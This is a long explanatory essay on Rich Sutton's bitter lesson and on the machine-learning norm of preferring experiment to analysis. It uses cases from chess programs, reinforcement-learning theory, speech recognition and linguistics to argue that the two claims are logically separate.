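# The bitter lesson and the preference for experiment over analysis in AI research

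## What the bitter lesson says and what the preference for experiment says

The bitter lesson is a claim about the history of artificial intelligence (AI), made by the computer scientist Rich Sutton in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods using growing amounts of computation eventually beat systems with human knowledge of the task built in, and by a large margin. The lesson is bitter for researchers because the approach they favoured keeps losing.

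The preference for experiment is a norm among researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems improve from data or experience instead of following hand-written rules. It has no founding essay. People who hold it think a researcher with an idea should write the code and run it, and should be reluctant to spend time working out beforehand whether or why the idea will work. They range from mild to harsh in how they put this.

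### Sutton's essay

The first of Sutton's four cases is computer chess, where most researchers tried to use human understanding of the game's special structure. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. A searching program tries out sequences of moves and replies, and picks the move that leads to the best outcome it has found. With more computation it looks further ahead, so it gets stronger without anyone understanding chess any better. Sutton recalls that the defeated researchers were not good losers. They said that "brute force" might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy and not how people played chess.

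Go, another board game, followed a similar pattern some twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and Sutton judged that all of this effort proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search at scale. Learning also mattered. A learning program adjusts its internal numbers in response to examples or results so that it does better next time. In self-play, the program plays against itself and learns a value function, which estimates how good a given position is. More computation allows more games and so a better estimate. Sutton calls methods general if they keep improving however much computation becomes available, and he names search and learning as the two that seem to do so.

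In speech recognition, the contest between human knowledge and computation began in the 1970s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a competition. Some entrants used human knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. The hidden Markov models needed much more computation, and they won. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, later took speech recognition further in the same direction, with less human knowledge, more computation and huge training sets.

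Computer vision is the fourth case. Early programs looked for edges, for "generalized cylinders" (simple solids that stand in for the parts of an object), or for SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image. Modern neural networks use none of these and perform much better. Sutton says that they use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

A convolutional network passes the same small detector over every part of an image, so anyone who uses one assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. This is an inductive bias, an assumption that makes a learning method prefer some solutions over others. Every learning method has some inductive bias, because any finite set of examples fits many different rules, so Sutton cannot be asking for systems with nothing built in. He asks researchers to build in only the methods that can find structure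 in the world, and to leave out the structure that people have already found. He wants "AI agents that can discover like we can". The difference between a broad inductive bias and domain knowledge, meaning what people know about the task itself, is a matter of degree, and convolution is a borderline case.

A system built without human domain knowledge can still be a specialist. A program that learns Go by self-play may contain no human strategy and be useless at everything else. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) draws this distinction while accepting the bitter lesson. Domain knowledge may become less useful while specialised systems remain as useful as before.

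From the four cases Sutton extracts a pattern in four steps:

1. Time and again, researchers put their own knowledge of a task into the AI system.
2. The system improves soon afterwards, without exception, and its builders find the work satisfying.
3. Over a longer period the gains plateau, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

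The second step is easy to overlook. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge works, and his complaint is about what happens afterwards.

Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and he generalises it to an exponential fall in the price of each unit of computation. Researchers mostly work as if the computation available to their agent were fixed, in which case using human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve the agent. But he says that massively more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project.

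Suppose that the price of computation halves every two years, and that expert rules help a program as much as eight times the computation would. After six years, a program without the rules can buy eight times the computation on the same budget, and it reaches the level at which the expert program started. But the expert program can also use the cheaper computation, and if it did so equally well, it would keep its eightfold lead indefinitely. Cheaper computation is therefore not enough to support the claim, and Sutton also needs his third step, the plateau. He gives three reasons to expect it: time researchers spend on one approach is time they do not spend on the other, they become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in, and human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less able to use more computation. He presents these as tendencies, and concedes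 that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other".

Formal semantics is an example of a plateau in language processing. Researchers wrote grammar and logic rules by hand to represent what sentences mean. According to *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), the representations were logically sound and supported genuine inference, but projects such as FrameNet and PropBank depended on people to annotate text by hand. This work was slow, expensive and inconsistent, so the approach grew only in proportion to human effort. Statistical systems use human labour once, to prepare the training data, and after that need only computation. This account supports Sutton's history, but it finds fault with the annotation, not the representations. Sutton's own diagnosis is harsher, since he thinks the contents of minds are too complex for any simple scheme to capture.

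### Three versions of the preference for experiment

Analysis is any attempt to work out what will happen, or why, before a trial or in place of one, whether by proof, model, calculation or careful argument. Machine learning researchers use scaling laws, for example, every day. These are regularities in how a network's error falls as computation, data or network size grows. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that they let researchers predict a large training run's final error before they pay for it. Supporters of the experiment-first norm differ over how much analysis is worth doing, and when.

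The weak version of the preference for experiment is that researchers should test what they claim. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complain that researchers present speculation as explanation and fail to find out where their gains come from. They cite a series of improvements in language modelling that had been credited to new network designs but came from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training starts. With equal tuning, a design hardly modified since 1997 performed best. They recommend, among other things, ablation studies, in which the researcher removes one component at a time to see which ones matter. But they allow for exceptions. A breakthrough paper on image classification proposed several techniques without ablations, and some turned out to be unnecessary, but the results were so strong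 and the experiments so costly that, they say, waiting was perhaps not worth it. This version is compatible with analysis, because an ablation tests an explanation that somebody has to supply.

A researcher who writes as LawrenceC argues in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* that researchers should test their ideas early. He once spent a month on networks with a tree-shaped structure because he thought language was "clearly" tree-shaped, and he thinks a few toy tasks would have exposed the mistake much sooner. He counts both running code and proving a non-trivial theorem as contact with reality, because either can show the researcher to be wrong. He also describes the opposite failure, in which a researcher believes only empirical results, stops asking why anything happens, and ends up searching almost blindly.

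The middle version is to try things before explaining them. In *Two rules for good research taste*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso writes that "Theory before validating experiments is like the cart before the horse". Research taste is the ability to judge in advance which problems and experiments are worth the effort, and he developed his partly through years in a mathematical branch of machine learning that disappointed him. Taken literally, his rule allows theory after the experiments, but he goes further and dismisses as "slop" any direction that needs a lot of mathematics and offers promise rather than impressive results. He grants that the theory of infinitely wide neural networks has led to something useful.

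The best-known argument over this version took place in December 2017. In an award speech at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Ali Rahimi, then at Google, said that machine learning "has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that its methods worked but that nobody understood them well. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He compared sticking to methods because one can prove things about them to "looking for your lost car keys under the street light" when one had lost them elsewhere. He also argued that the demand for guarantees had led the field to abandon neural networks for more than a decade, even though they already worked.

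Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than this suggests. In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi accepted that alchemical methods are important and asked for "simple experiments" and "simple theorems" that newcomers could learn from. His co-author, Benjamin Recht, wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they both wanted "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". Their request for controlled experiments that explain something is close to the weak version. LeCun defended the middle version, but he also called understanding a good thing. A post on the blog Windows on Theory, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), accepted LeCun's point where the goal is practical, but added that someone who wants understanding may sensibly begin with what is easiest to analyse.

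The word "alchemy" has stuck. Zico Kolter subtitled a 2024 conference keynote "A lukewarm defense of alchemy", and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, still describe the training of large models as "more alchemy than science". They also use LeCun's example of the steam engine, but to make a different point. Thermodynamics came after the engine and explained much more than engines. Trial and error produced the aeroplane, and the resulting theory of flight led to better aircraft. This history supports trying things before explaining them, but not leaving out the explanation.

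The strong version of the preference for experiment is that analysis is not worth the time. Mukherjee, in *Just do the experiment*, writes that in fields such as biology and machine learning, "where we understand little mechanistically", it is better to skip theorising about promising ideas. His example is Jon Wolff, who injected mice with DNA and messenger RNA when his colleagues were sure that the body would destroy the RNA. Wolff expected the molecules to need a fatty wrapping, but the wrapped injections did little, and the bare ones, included only as a control, produced the proteins he was after. The example shows experts reasoning confidently to a false conclusion, but it is a single case, remembered because it came out well, and it does not show how often such sceptics are right. Mukherjee limits his advice to fields with little mechanistic understanding, so it should apply less to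 machine learning as that understanding grows.

Companies use similar language about releasing products. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* commits the company to learning from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". Fortune (2025) describes iterative deployment as releasing AI systems, learning from how people use them, and refining the safety measures accordingly, so the experiment here is a public release. The word "just" leaves some room for theory, which puts OpenAI nearer the middle version than the strong one.

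### The two claims side by side

| | Bitter lesson | Experiment-first norm |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it addresses | People deciding what to build into an AI system | People deciding how to spend research time |
| What it evaluates | Methods inside the system: search and learning against domain knowledge | Ways of doing research: trials against analysis |
| Over what period | Longer than a typical project, often decades | The life of a project, usually weeks or months |
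| What would refute it | Systems with built-in domain knowledge that keep their lead as computation grows | Researchers who analyse first and reach equally good results with less time and computation |

The last row needs some care because Sutton sets no date for "the long run", which lets a defender of his view answer any present success of built-in knowledge by asking for more time. A fair test would compare systems with and without the built-in structure at several levels of computation and see whether the gap closes and then reverses. Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio argue that in one respect the gap will not close, because a system can generalise reliably to unfamiliar situations only if it has inductive biases that scale does not supply. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) points out that neither side has settled the matter, since Sutton's argument is historical, while Goyal and Bengio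 list candidate biases without testing broadly whether current systems already have them.

A norm is advice, so evidence can more easily show that it is bad advice than that it is false. A fair test of the middle and strong versions would compare researchers who analyse first with researchers who experiment first, on similar problems, by what each group achieved and spent. Garriga-Alonso, LeCun and Mukherjee instead cite careers, historical examples and anecdotes.

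Suppose Sutton is right about the last seventy years of AI and the next twenty. A researcher who accepts this has a reason to leave human strategy out of her chess program. Does she also have a reason to run her next experiment before thinking it through?

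## Why the two claims can come apart

The bitter lesson does not by itself give a researcher a reason to prefer experiment over analysis. Sutton does not discuss how researchers should find the general methods he recommends. They might discover one by running code or derive it on paper. Similarly, a programmer can copy chess strategy from a book or work it out by playing thousands of test games. Researchers have combined these two choices, what to build into the agent and how to work, in every possible way. The table sorts some examples by their main approach, though none is a pure case.

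| | Mostly trials | Mostly analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Domain knowledge built in** | Evaluation functions in the chess programs Deep Blue and Stockfish | Hand-written grammars |
| **General method** | Batch normalisation | The policy gradient theorem |

### Chess knowledge built in by trial

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, is Sutton's first example of search defeating chess knowledge. It examined about 200 million positions a second on 480 purpose-built chips. But a chess search usually has to stop long before checkmate, and the program then uses an evaluation function to score the position. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of the machine's builders, name five things that contributed to the win, and two of them, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games, are chess knowledge.

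Deep Blue's evaluation function used roughly 8,000 features of a position. One was that a rook is worth more on a file (a column of the board) with no pawn in its way. If the pawn in the way might leave the file by capturing an enemy pawn, Deep Blue's builders gave the rook about half the value of an open file. This rule was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Michael Nielsen, who considers Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge, cites the rule as one example among many.

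The designers began with the evaluation terms they found in chess books. They then added terms for the known weaknesses of computer players, and left connections on the chip for extra circuits in case new weaknesses appeared. Several features came from studying games that earlier versions had lost. The team could see from the losses where the program was weak, but they still needed someone who understood chess to work out what was missing.

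Stockfish, an open-source chess program, went much further with trials. Since 2013 its developers have tested proposed changes on Fishtest, a system that runs on computers lent by volunteers. The new version plays the current one, often for tens of thousands of games, and the developers accept or reject the change based on the result, without requiring an explanation of why it helps.

Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes the procedure, a form of sequential testing. For example, testers might want to tell a useless change from one worth two rating points, with a 5% chance of error either way. As results arrive, the system calculates how much more probable they are if the change is worth two points than if it is worth nothing. The testers accept the change at 19 to 1 in favour, reject it at 19 to 1 against, and otherwise run more games, so clear cases end early. Fishtest scores games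 in pairs, with five possible results from two losses to two wins, and the developers report that this saves a lot of computation compared with counting single wins, draws and losses. To tune numerical settings, Fishtest shifts many of them at once in random directions and keeps moving towards values that play better.

These savings come from statistical theory, so analysis has a part even here. Stockfish's developers use it to design the trials, then use the results to decide what goes into the program. Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in the first year of Fishtest. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. By the release of version 16, the developers could run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores.

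Until 2020 most of this effort went into an evaluation function people had written by hand. In August of that year the developers added a small neural network to do the same job. They had trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, so it learned to estimate the result of a search without running one. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the version with the network won 24,193 of 60,000 games against the version without it and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo points.

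The developers kept the old evaluation unchanged for several more releases, in case it helped them find new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it led to neither. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* describes it as about a quarter of the program's code. In three matches of 100,000 games each, deleting it weakened the program by around two rating points. Stockfish moved to a fully neural evaluation with version 16.1.

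Stockfish's success still can't be credited to general methods alone. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that Stockfish's first network was hundreds of times smaller than the best network of Leela Chess Zero, a rival program that learned by playing itself. Stockfish won by using the small network in a very efficient conventional search, which still contains rules that people designed.

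The project separates the two choices unusually well, because a strict habit of experiment did not commit its developers to either hand-written knowledge or a learned network. For seven years, mass testing favoured better and better hand-written chess knowledge. Then the same kind of testing favoured a learned network, and in 2020 the developers changed what they built into the evaluation while working exactly as before.

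### A general method derived on paper

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by observing the state of its surroundings at each step, taking an action and receiving a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. Let ρ be the long-run average reward per step. To improve its policy, the agent needs the gradient of ρ, the direction in which to change θ so that ρ rises fastest.

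A small change in θ alters both what the agent does in each state and which states it ends up in. The agent can calculate the first effect from its own policy, but the second depends on how the world works, which the agent does not know.

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave a short proof that the gradient can be written without any term for the second effect:

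∂ρ/∂θ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ [∂π(s, a)/∂θ] · Q(s, a)

Here d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, and π(s, a) is the probability that it takes action a there. Q(s, a) is the total reward, over and above the average, that it can expect after taking action a in state s. The proof has five steps:

1. Define V(s), the value of being in state s, as the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take there.
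2. Write Q(s, a) as the expected immediate reward, minus ρ, plus the expected value V of the next state.
3. Work out how V(s) changes with θ. Part of the change comes from the new action probabilities, and the rest from changes in Q. The immediate rewards and the chances of moving between states belong to the world and do not depend on θ, so Q can change only through ρ and the value of the next state.
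4. Rearrange to isolate the change in ρ. It equals the effect of the new action probabilities in s, plus the expected change in the next state's value, minus the change in the value of s itself.
5. Average this over all states, weighting each by d(s). In the long run the agent's distribution over states is the same one step later, so the last two terms have equal averages and cancel. The formula above is what remains.

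A toy case makes the result easier to believe. A machine is either idle or working and earns one point per minute of work. An idle machine starts work in the next minute with probability p, which is its policy. A working machine keeps working for the next minute with probability ½, whatever it does. The long-run share of time the machine spends working is p/(p + ½). If p rises from 0.50 to 0.51, that share rises from 0.500 to about 0.505.

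The theorem gives the same answer through a different calculation. At p = 0.50 the machine is idle half the time. Starting work is worth one point more than waiting, because the machine earns a point for that minute and its expected earnings afterwards are the same either way. Raising p by 0.01 therefore gains ½ × 0.01 × 1 = 0.005. This calculation doesn't require knowing how the share of working time depends on p.

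An agent that follows its own policy automatically visits states in the right proportions, so it can estimate the gradient by averaging over its experience. Ronald Williams's earlier algorithm, REINFORCE, did this using the rewards the agent received in place of Q, but it learned slowly because those rewards vary greatly from one run to the next. Sutton and his co-authors proved that a learned estimate can replace Q without biasing the gradient, provided its form matches the policy's in a precise way. They also showed that the estimate need only capture how much better each action is than the others in the same state, so people building such systems knew what the estimate should learn.

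From there they proved that the procedure converges to a locally optimal policy, one that no small adjustment would improve. The dominant approach at the time had no such guarantee. It estimated the value of each action and always chose the one with the highest estimate, so a tiny change in an estimate could change the choice. Researchers had found simple problems on which such methods never settled on a policy.

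The guarantee requires steps that shrink over time and a value estimate fitted completely at every stage. John Tsitsiklis suggested to the authors that the matching condition may hold only for estimates of a simple linear kind. People who train large networks this way usually work outside these conditions. Although the paper contains no experiments, it doesn't conflict with *The Bitter Lesson*, because its method contains no knowledge of any particular task.

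### Two general methods with mixed histories

Temporal-difference learning, another method closely associated with Sutton, did not start with a proof. Conventional learning compares a prediction with the final outcome, while a temporal-difference method compares it with the next prediction. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, uses the example of forecasting Saturday's weather. If Monday's forecast gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 75%, the method raises its predictions for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday.

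He proved with simple algebra that this need not lose anything. Suppose the forecasts from Monday to Friday are 50, 75, 60, 80 and 90, and it then rains, which counts as 100. Monday's error of 50 equals the sum of the later changes, 25 − 15 + 20 + 10 + 10. One version of the method therefore makes the same total adjustments as a standard learning rule, but it spreads the work over the week and often needs far less memory.

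Other versions give more weight to recent predictions, and these can learn something different from the standard rule. Suppose a program reaches an unfamiliar position in a board game, and then a position that it knows leads to a loss 90% of the time, but this time it wins. The standard rule associates the unfamiliar position with winning, while a temporal-difference method more sensibly rates it as bad.

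Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program used temporal-difference learning, and other programs used it later. Sutton says that these methods worked well before anyone had a theory of why. His paper proved convergence and optimality for special cases, and later work extended the convergence results. This history fits LeCun's claim that working devices come before their theory, but the proofs also helped turn a component of a few programs into a method that people could study on its own.

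The Baum–Welch algorithm, which trains hidden Markov models, the statistical method that won in Sutton's speech example, had a more complicated history. Lloyd Welch devised it in 1963 at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton, as his colleague Jack Ferguson recounts in *A conversation with John (jack) Ferguson about Lloyd Welch* (2023). The Russian engineer Stratonovich had already shown how to infer the hidden states when the model's probabilities are known. Welch wanted to learn the probabilities from the data alone.

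The algorithm starts with a guess, which can be random. Using that guess, it calculates how likely it is that the system moved from state i to state j at each moment, given the whole sequence of data, and adds up these probabilities over time. If the totals are 30 departures from state i, 12 of them to state j, the new probability of moving from i to j is 12/30, or 0.4. It repeats the whole calculation with the new numbers.

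Welch argued informally that each update ought to produce a better model because it takes account of all the data. Leonard Baum agreed but wanted a proof. He noticed that the probability of the data could be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients, and guessed that the update should increase any such polynomial. Baum never programmed, so a colleague tried it on many generated polynomials, and the value rose at every step in every case. For a year or two Baum asked visiting mathematicians why this happened, until one of them, Jack Eagon, found a proof, which he and Baum published in 1967.

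The informal argument came first, followed by a mathematical conjecture, a computer trial and a proof. Ferguson's account is one man's recollection, and he admits to being biased in Welch's favour, but the published record confirms what he says Baum's group proved. Rabiner writes in *First-Hand* that Jim Baker brought the method to speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University after reading Baum's papers. One of the best examples of the bitter lesson therefore came to speech researchers from published mathematics.

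### Knowledge by analysis, and a general method by trial

Hand-written grammars are an example of domain knowledge that people work out by reasoning and then build into a system. A linguist might write that a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, that a verb phrase can be a verb followed by a noun phrase, and that either kind of phrase can take a prepositional phrase such as "with the telescope". Linguists arrive at such rules mainly by considering which strings of words a speaker would accept. In the early 1970s, William Woods's LUNAR system used a large grammar of this general type to answer geologists' typed English questions about rock samples from the Moon.

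The rules above are sensible, and they give two structures for "I saw the man with the telescope", depending on who has the telescope. A second prepositional phrase raises the number to five, and a third to fourteen. All of these structures are grammatical, so the rules alone are not enough to choose between them. The grammar writer has to add knowledge about men, hills and telescopes. Statistical systems eventually did better by learning from examples which structures are common. Grammar writers did try their rules on sentences, but they derived the rules by reflecting on the language. A physicist who builds a known symmetry of nature into a neural network also adds domain knowledge by analysis, often with better results.

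Batch normalisation is the opposite case. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015 to speed up the training of deep networks. During training, a network processes examples in small batches. For each internal signal, batch normalisation subtracts the batch's mean from each value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. It then rescales and shifts the result by two numbers that the network learns. The procedure is the same for photographs and recordings of speech. Ioffe and Szegedy reported that an image classifier with batch normalisation reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

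Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy attributed the gain from batch normalisation to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". As the early layers of a network learn, the inputs to the later layers keep changing, and they thought that normalising the signals helped by keeping those inputs stable. In his 2017 alchemy speech, Ali Rahimi cited this explanation as one the field repeated without good evidence. The following year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested it by adding random, constantly changing noise after the normalisation step, which made the inputs to later layers unstable again. The networks still trained about as well as those with ordinary batch normalisation. The researchers proposed instead that the technique makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so that training can safely take larger steps.

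Ioffe and Szegedy had a theory to guide them when they developed batch normalisation, and earlier researchers already knew that normalising a network's inputs speeds up learning. But engineers adopted the technique because it worked in trials, and they kept using it when the theory came into doubt.

### What the four combinations prove

Neither claim entails the other. Someone could accept that general methods win in the long run and still think the best way to find them is to derive them, as Sutton and his co-authors did with the policy gradient. Someone else could judge every change by testing it, without explaining why it works, and find for years that hand-written knowledge keeps passing the tests, as Stockfish's developers did.

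The two choices could still be related. The cases were picked to fill the table, so we cannot use them to estimate how common each combination is. If trials produced 80% of successful general methods but only 40% of successful systems with built-in domain knowledge, all four boxes would still be full, even though general methods would be clearly associated with trials. Estimating the real percentages would require a sample of methods chosen without regard to the table and a rule for classifying methods with mixed histories, such as Baum–Welch.

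Even if trials produced most of the successful general methods, that wouldn't show that researchers should put experiment first, because they might have spent most of their time on trials. To decide how to spend the next month, a researcher would need to know what a month of experiment and a month of analysis each produce on average, counting the months that produced nothing.

One claim could also be evidence for the other without entailing it. Experts who reasoned about chess were repeatedly wrong about what would make a good chess program, so one might trust experts who reason about learning methods a little less. How much less depends on whether the two kinds of reasoning fail for the same causes. The four combinations don't establish whether they do.

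### The same distinction in philosophy and psychology

Philosophers have long used "empiricism" for two views. The first is that minds get their knowledge from experience and are not born with it. The second is that investigators should settle questions by observation and experiment. Sutton's advice about what to build resembles the first view, and the experiment-first norm resembles the second.

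The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends the first view in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), using modern neural networks as evidence. He argues that empiricists such as John Locke and David Hume never thought the mind was completely blank at birth. They thought it had general faculties, such as memory, imagination and attention, but denied that it came with knowledge of particular subjects. An agent built as Sutton recommends closely fits this description, since it has general ways of learning but no built-in theory of chess or grammar.

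In practice, the two kinds of empiricism are easy to separate. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old infants a screen that seemed to swing through the space occupied by a solid box. The infants looked longer at this than at a possible event. Spelke has used results of this kind to argue that some knowledge of objects is inborn, thus rejecting empiricism about minds on experimental grounds. In 2007, Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi proved mathematically that an ideal learner with unlimited computation could learn a language from examples alone, which supports empiricism about minds without an experiment.

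Psychology has a closer precedent. George Graham's entry on behaviourism in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* distinguishes methodological behaviourism from psychological behaviourism. The first is a rule that psychologists should study behaviour and leave out private mental states. The second is a theory that explains the behaviour of people and animals by stimuli, responses and a history of reward and punishment. B. F. Skinner held a version of the theory but rejected the rule, because he thought that thoughts and feelings were behaviour that a science could study. Many cognitive psychologists do roughly the reverse, by recording only observable data, such as reaction times and errors, and explaining them by processes inside the mind.

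Temporal-difference learning belongs with the theory. Sutton notes that he and Andrew Barto had proposed such methods as models of classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food. The modeled learner gets its predictions entirely from experience, but Sutton used algebra to find out what it would do.

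## How slogans confuse the two claims

Psychologists have separate names for the behaviourist theory and the behaviourist rule. AI researchers have no such names, and they use "search", "learning" and "knowledge" both for what an agent does and for what they do themselves. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton usually makes clear which he means. But people rarely quote his sentences in full, and a short phrase can leave out the words that made its meaning clear.

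### "Human knowledge"

On 18 May 2026 Sutton posted a version of the bitter lesson in 26 words. He recalled its gist on a venture capital firm's podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. "Don't be distracted by human knowledge", he began, and then advised researchers to focus on methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning. Taken alone, the opening could be any of these instructions:

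- Do not write what experts know about a task, such as chess strategy, into the agent.
- Do not train the agent on material that people made, such as text from the internet.
- Do not rely on what scientists know about how learning methods behave.

Sutton gives the instruction about experts in his essay, where he complains of researchers who use "their human knowledge of the domain". The words "of the domain" exclude knowledge of how learning works. He could hardly want researchers to ignore that knowledge, since temporal-difference learning and the policy gradient theorem consist of it. He told Sequoia Capital that "you need fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation.

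One reply to the 26-word post was that the lesson applies "to how you work, not just what you build". This explicitly turns the bitter lesson into a rule about working, but the rule is vague. A programmer who uses AI agents might take it as advice not to write them long step-by-step instructions, because the next model will not need them. Those instructions are part of a system she is building, so this is the ordinary bitter lesson applied to a small system. A researcher might instead take it as advice to run an experiment whenever she is tempted to think a problem through. This reading also assumes that a researcher's understanding stops helping, as built-in chess strategy did. Claims that research taste is overrated depend on the same assumption. Sutton's four cases do not test it, because they compare programs with other programs.

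### Knowledge in the training data

People also disagree about whether large language models (LLMs), the networks trained on enormous amounts of text that power today's chatbots, confirm the bitter lesson. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026, ICLR Blogposts) separates two readings of Sutton's essay. The "soft" reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation, while the "hard" reading is that "scale is all you need". Rogers doubts that many language researchers are seriously committed to the hard reading, because LLMs have faults, such as factual errors, that nobody knows how to fix.

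Even "scale is all you need" is ambiguous. It can mean that more computation and data are enough to make an agent more capable, or that a research group need only enlarge its training runs. The second reading doesn't support a preference for experiment over analysis, because it would make small experiments with new ideas as unnecessary as theory. The first leaves researchers more to do. Rogers notes that some people think their job is to design the best ways of using computation, while others think it is to define problems and evaluate solutions. Both jobs involve analysis as well as trials.

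Rogers's main point is about training data. She reads Sutton as writing about the knowledge of the people who build the system, so researchers can follow his advice by keeping their own expertise out of a model and still fill it with the knowledge of everyone who wrote the training text. She thinks the examples of chess and Go misled readers here. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, choose where to learn, and get information of the same quality each time, whereas text has to be written by someone, researchers have to use what exists, and its quality depends on the writers' incentives. She concludes that scaling up LLMs has made the field more dependent on human knowledge.

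Researchers also choose which text to train on. In a data ablation, they train models on different selections and keep the selection whose model does best on tests they picked beforehand. Rogers sees this as a successor to the old practice of writing hundreds of language patterns by hand, with hundreds of examples now replacing each pattern. A laboratory that works this way follows the experiment-first norm closely, since it judges every selection by trial, but if Rogers is right, it is also putting knowledge of particular tasks into its models. The comparison is loose because nobody has to state the patterns. Rogers considers that a further drawback, since researchers then don't know which patterns they have covered.

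Rogers limits her argument to subjects where human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to learn, and she treats abstract logic separately. In mathematics, for example, a proof checker can verify whether a model's proof is correct, so more computation can produce more useful practice, much as it does in Go.

Sutton partly agrees with her. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that people use the bitter lesson to justify scaling up LLMs. Sutton replied that LLMs do use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would put LLMs on the losing side of another bitter lesson. By 2026 he was calling LLMs a positive example because absorbing the internet let researchers scale up enormously, and a negative one because the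 internet is finite.

Patel asked why researchers could not start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton granted that starting from human knowledge need not be bad, but said that it always had been in practice, and speculated that this was because people get locked into it. The slogan "LLMs prove the bitter lesson" is fairly safe if "human knowledge" means rules that researchers write, but if it includes the text that LLMs are trained on, Sutton himself regards the question as open.

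### "Every time I fire a linguist"

Rogers illustrates the bitter lesson in language processing with an older slogan. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech recognition research, reportedly said that every time he fired a linguist, the speech recogniser's performance went up.

Nobody is sure of the exact wording of Jelinek's remark. Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* cites a textbook by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin for Jelinek's recollection, "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up", which he dated to December 1988. Cox (2010), in *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, found that Jelinek's slides for a 2004 talk appeared to give a 1988 paper of his as the source, though Cox could not say whether Jelinek had published it. One printed reference gives 1998, probably a misprint. In the title of the 2004 talk, which he gave on accepting a prize, Jelinek said that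 some of his best friends were linguists. The harsher wording still stuck. After his death, a commenter on Language Log's *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010) remembered that Jelinek had been famous for it at the commenter's workplace.

"Fire" suggests a policy, while "leaves" describes something a manager happened to notice. Neither version describes a controlled comparison. A group that improves its recogniser most months will see an improvement after almost anyone leaves, whether that person is a linguist or a statistician.

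Jelinek's slogan could mean that a speech recogniser improves when its builders stop writing linguistic rules into it, or that a research group improves when it stops employing people who try to understand language. People who quote it to support the bitter lesson need the first claim, but those who quote it against analysis need the second. Jelinek's own work is poor evidence for the second claim because it relied on mathematical analysis. He called the 1988 paper "Applying Information Theoretic Methods: Evaluation of Grammar Quality", and in 1977 he and three colleagues had used information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty, to define perplexity, a measure of how hard a speech recognition task is.

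Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a system has to choose from at each point. Suppose a speaker says three words, and a model of the language had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its inverse is 64, and the cube root of 64, taken because there are three words, gives a perplexity of 4. Researchers can use perplexity to compare a grammar with a purely statistical model before connecting either to a recogniser, as long as both assign probabilities to words. Jelinek wanted less linguistic theory in the recogniser, but he used a good deal of mathematical theory to build it.

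*A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) describes his group as part of a longer pattern in which language processing has switched between empiricism and rationalism every couple of decades. In this account, empiricists led in the 1950s, rationalists such as Noam Chomsky in the 1970s, and empiricists again, including the IBM speech group, in the 1990s. The 1950s empiricists included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory by proving theorems. So "empiricist" in this history must mean someone who gets knowledge of language from data, not someone who prefers trials to mathematics.

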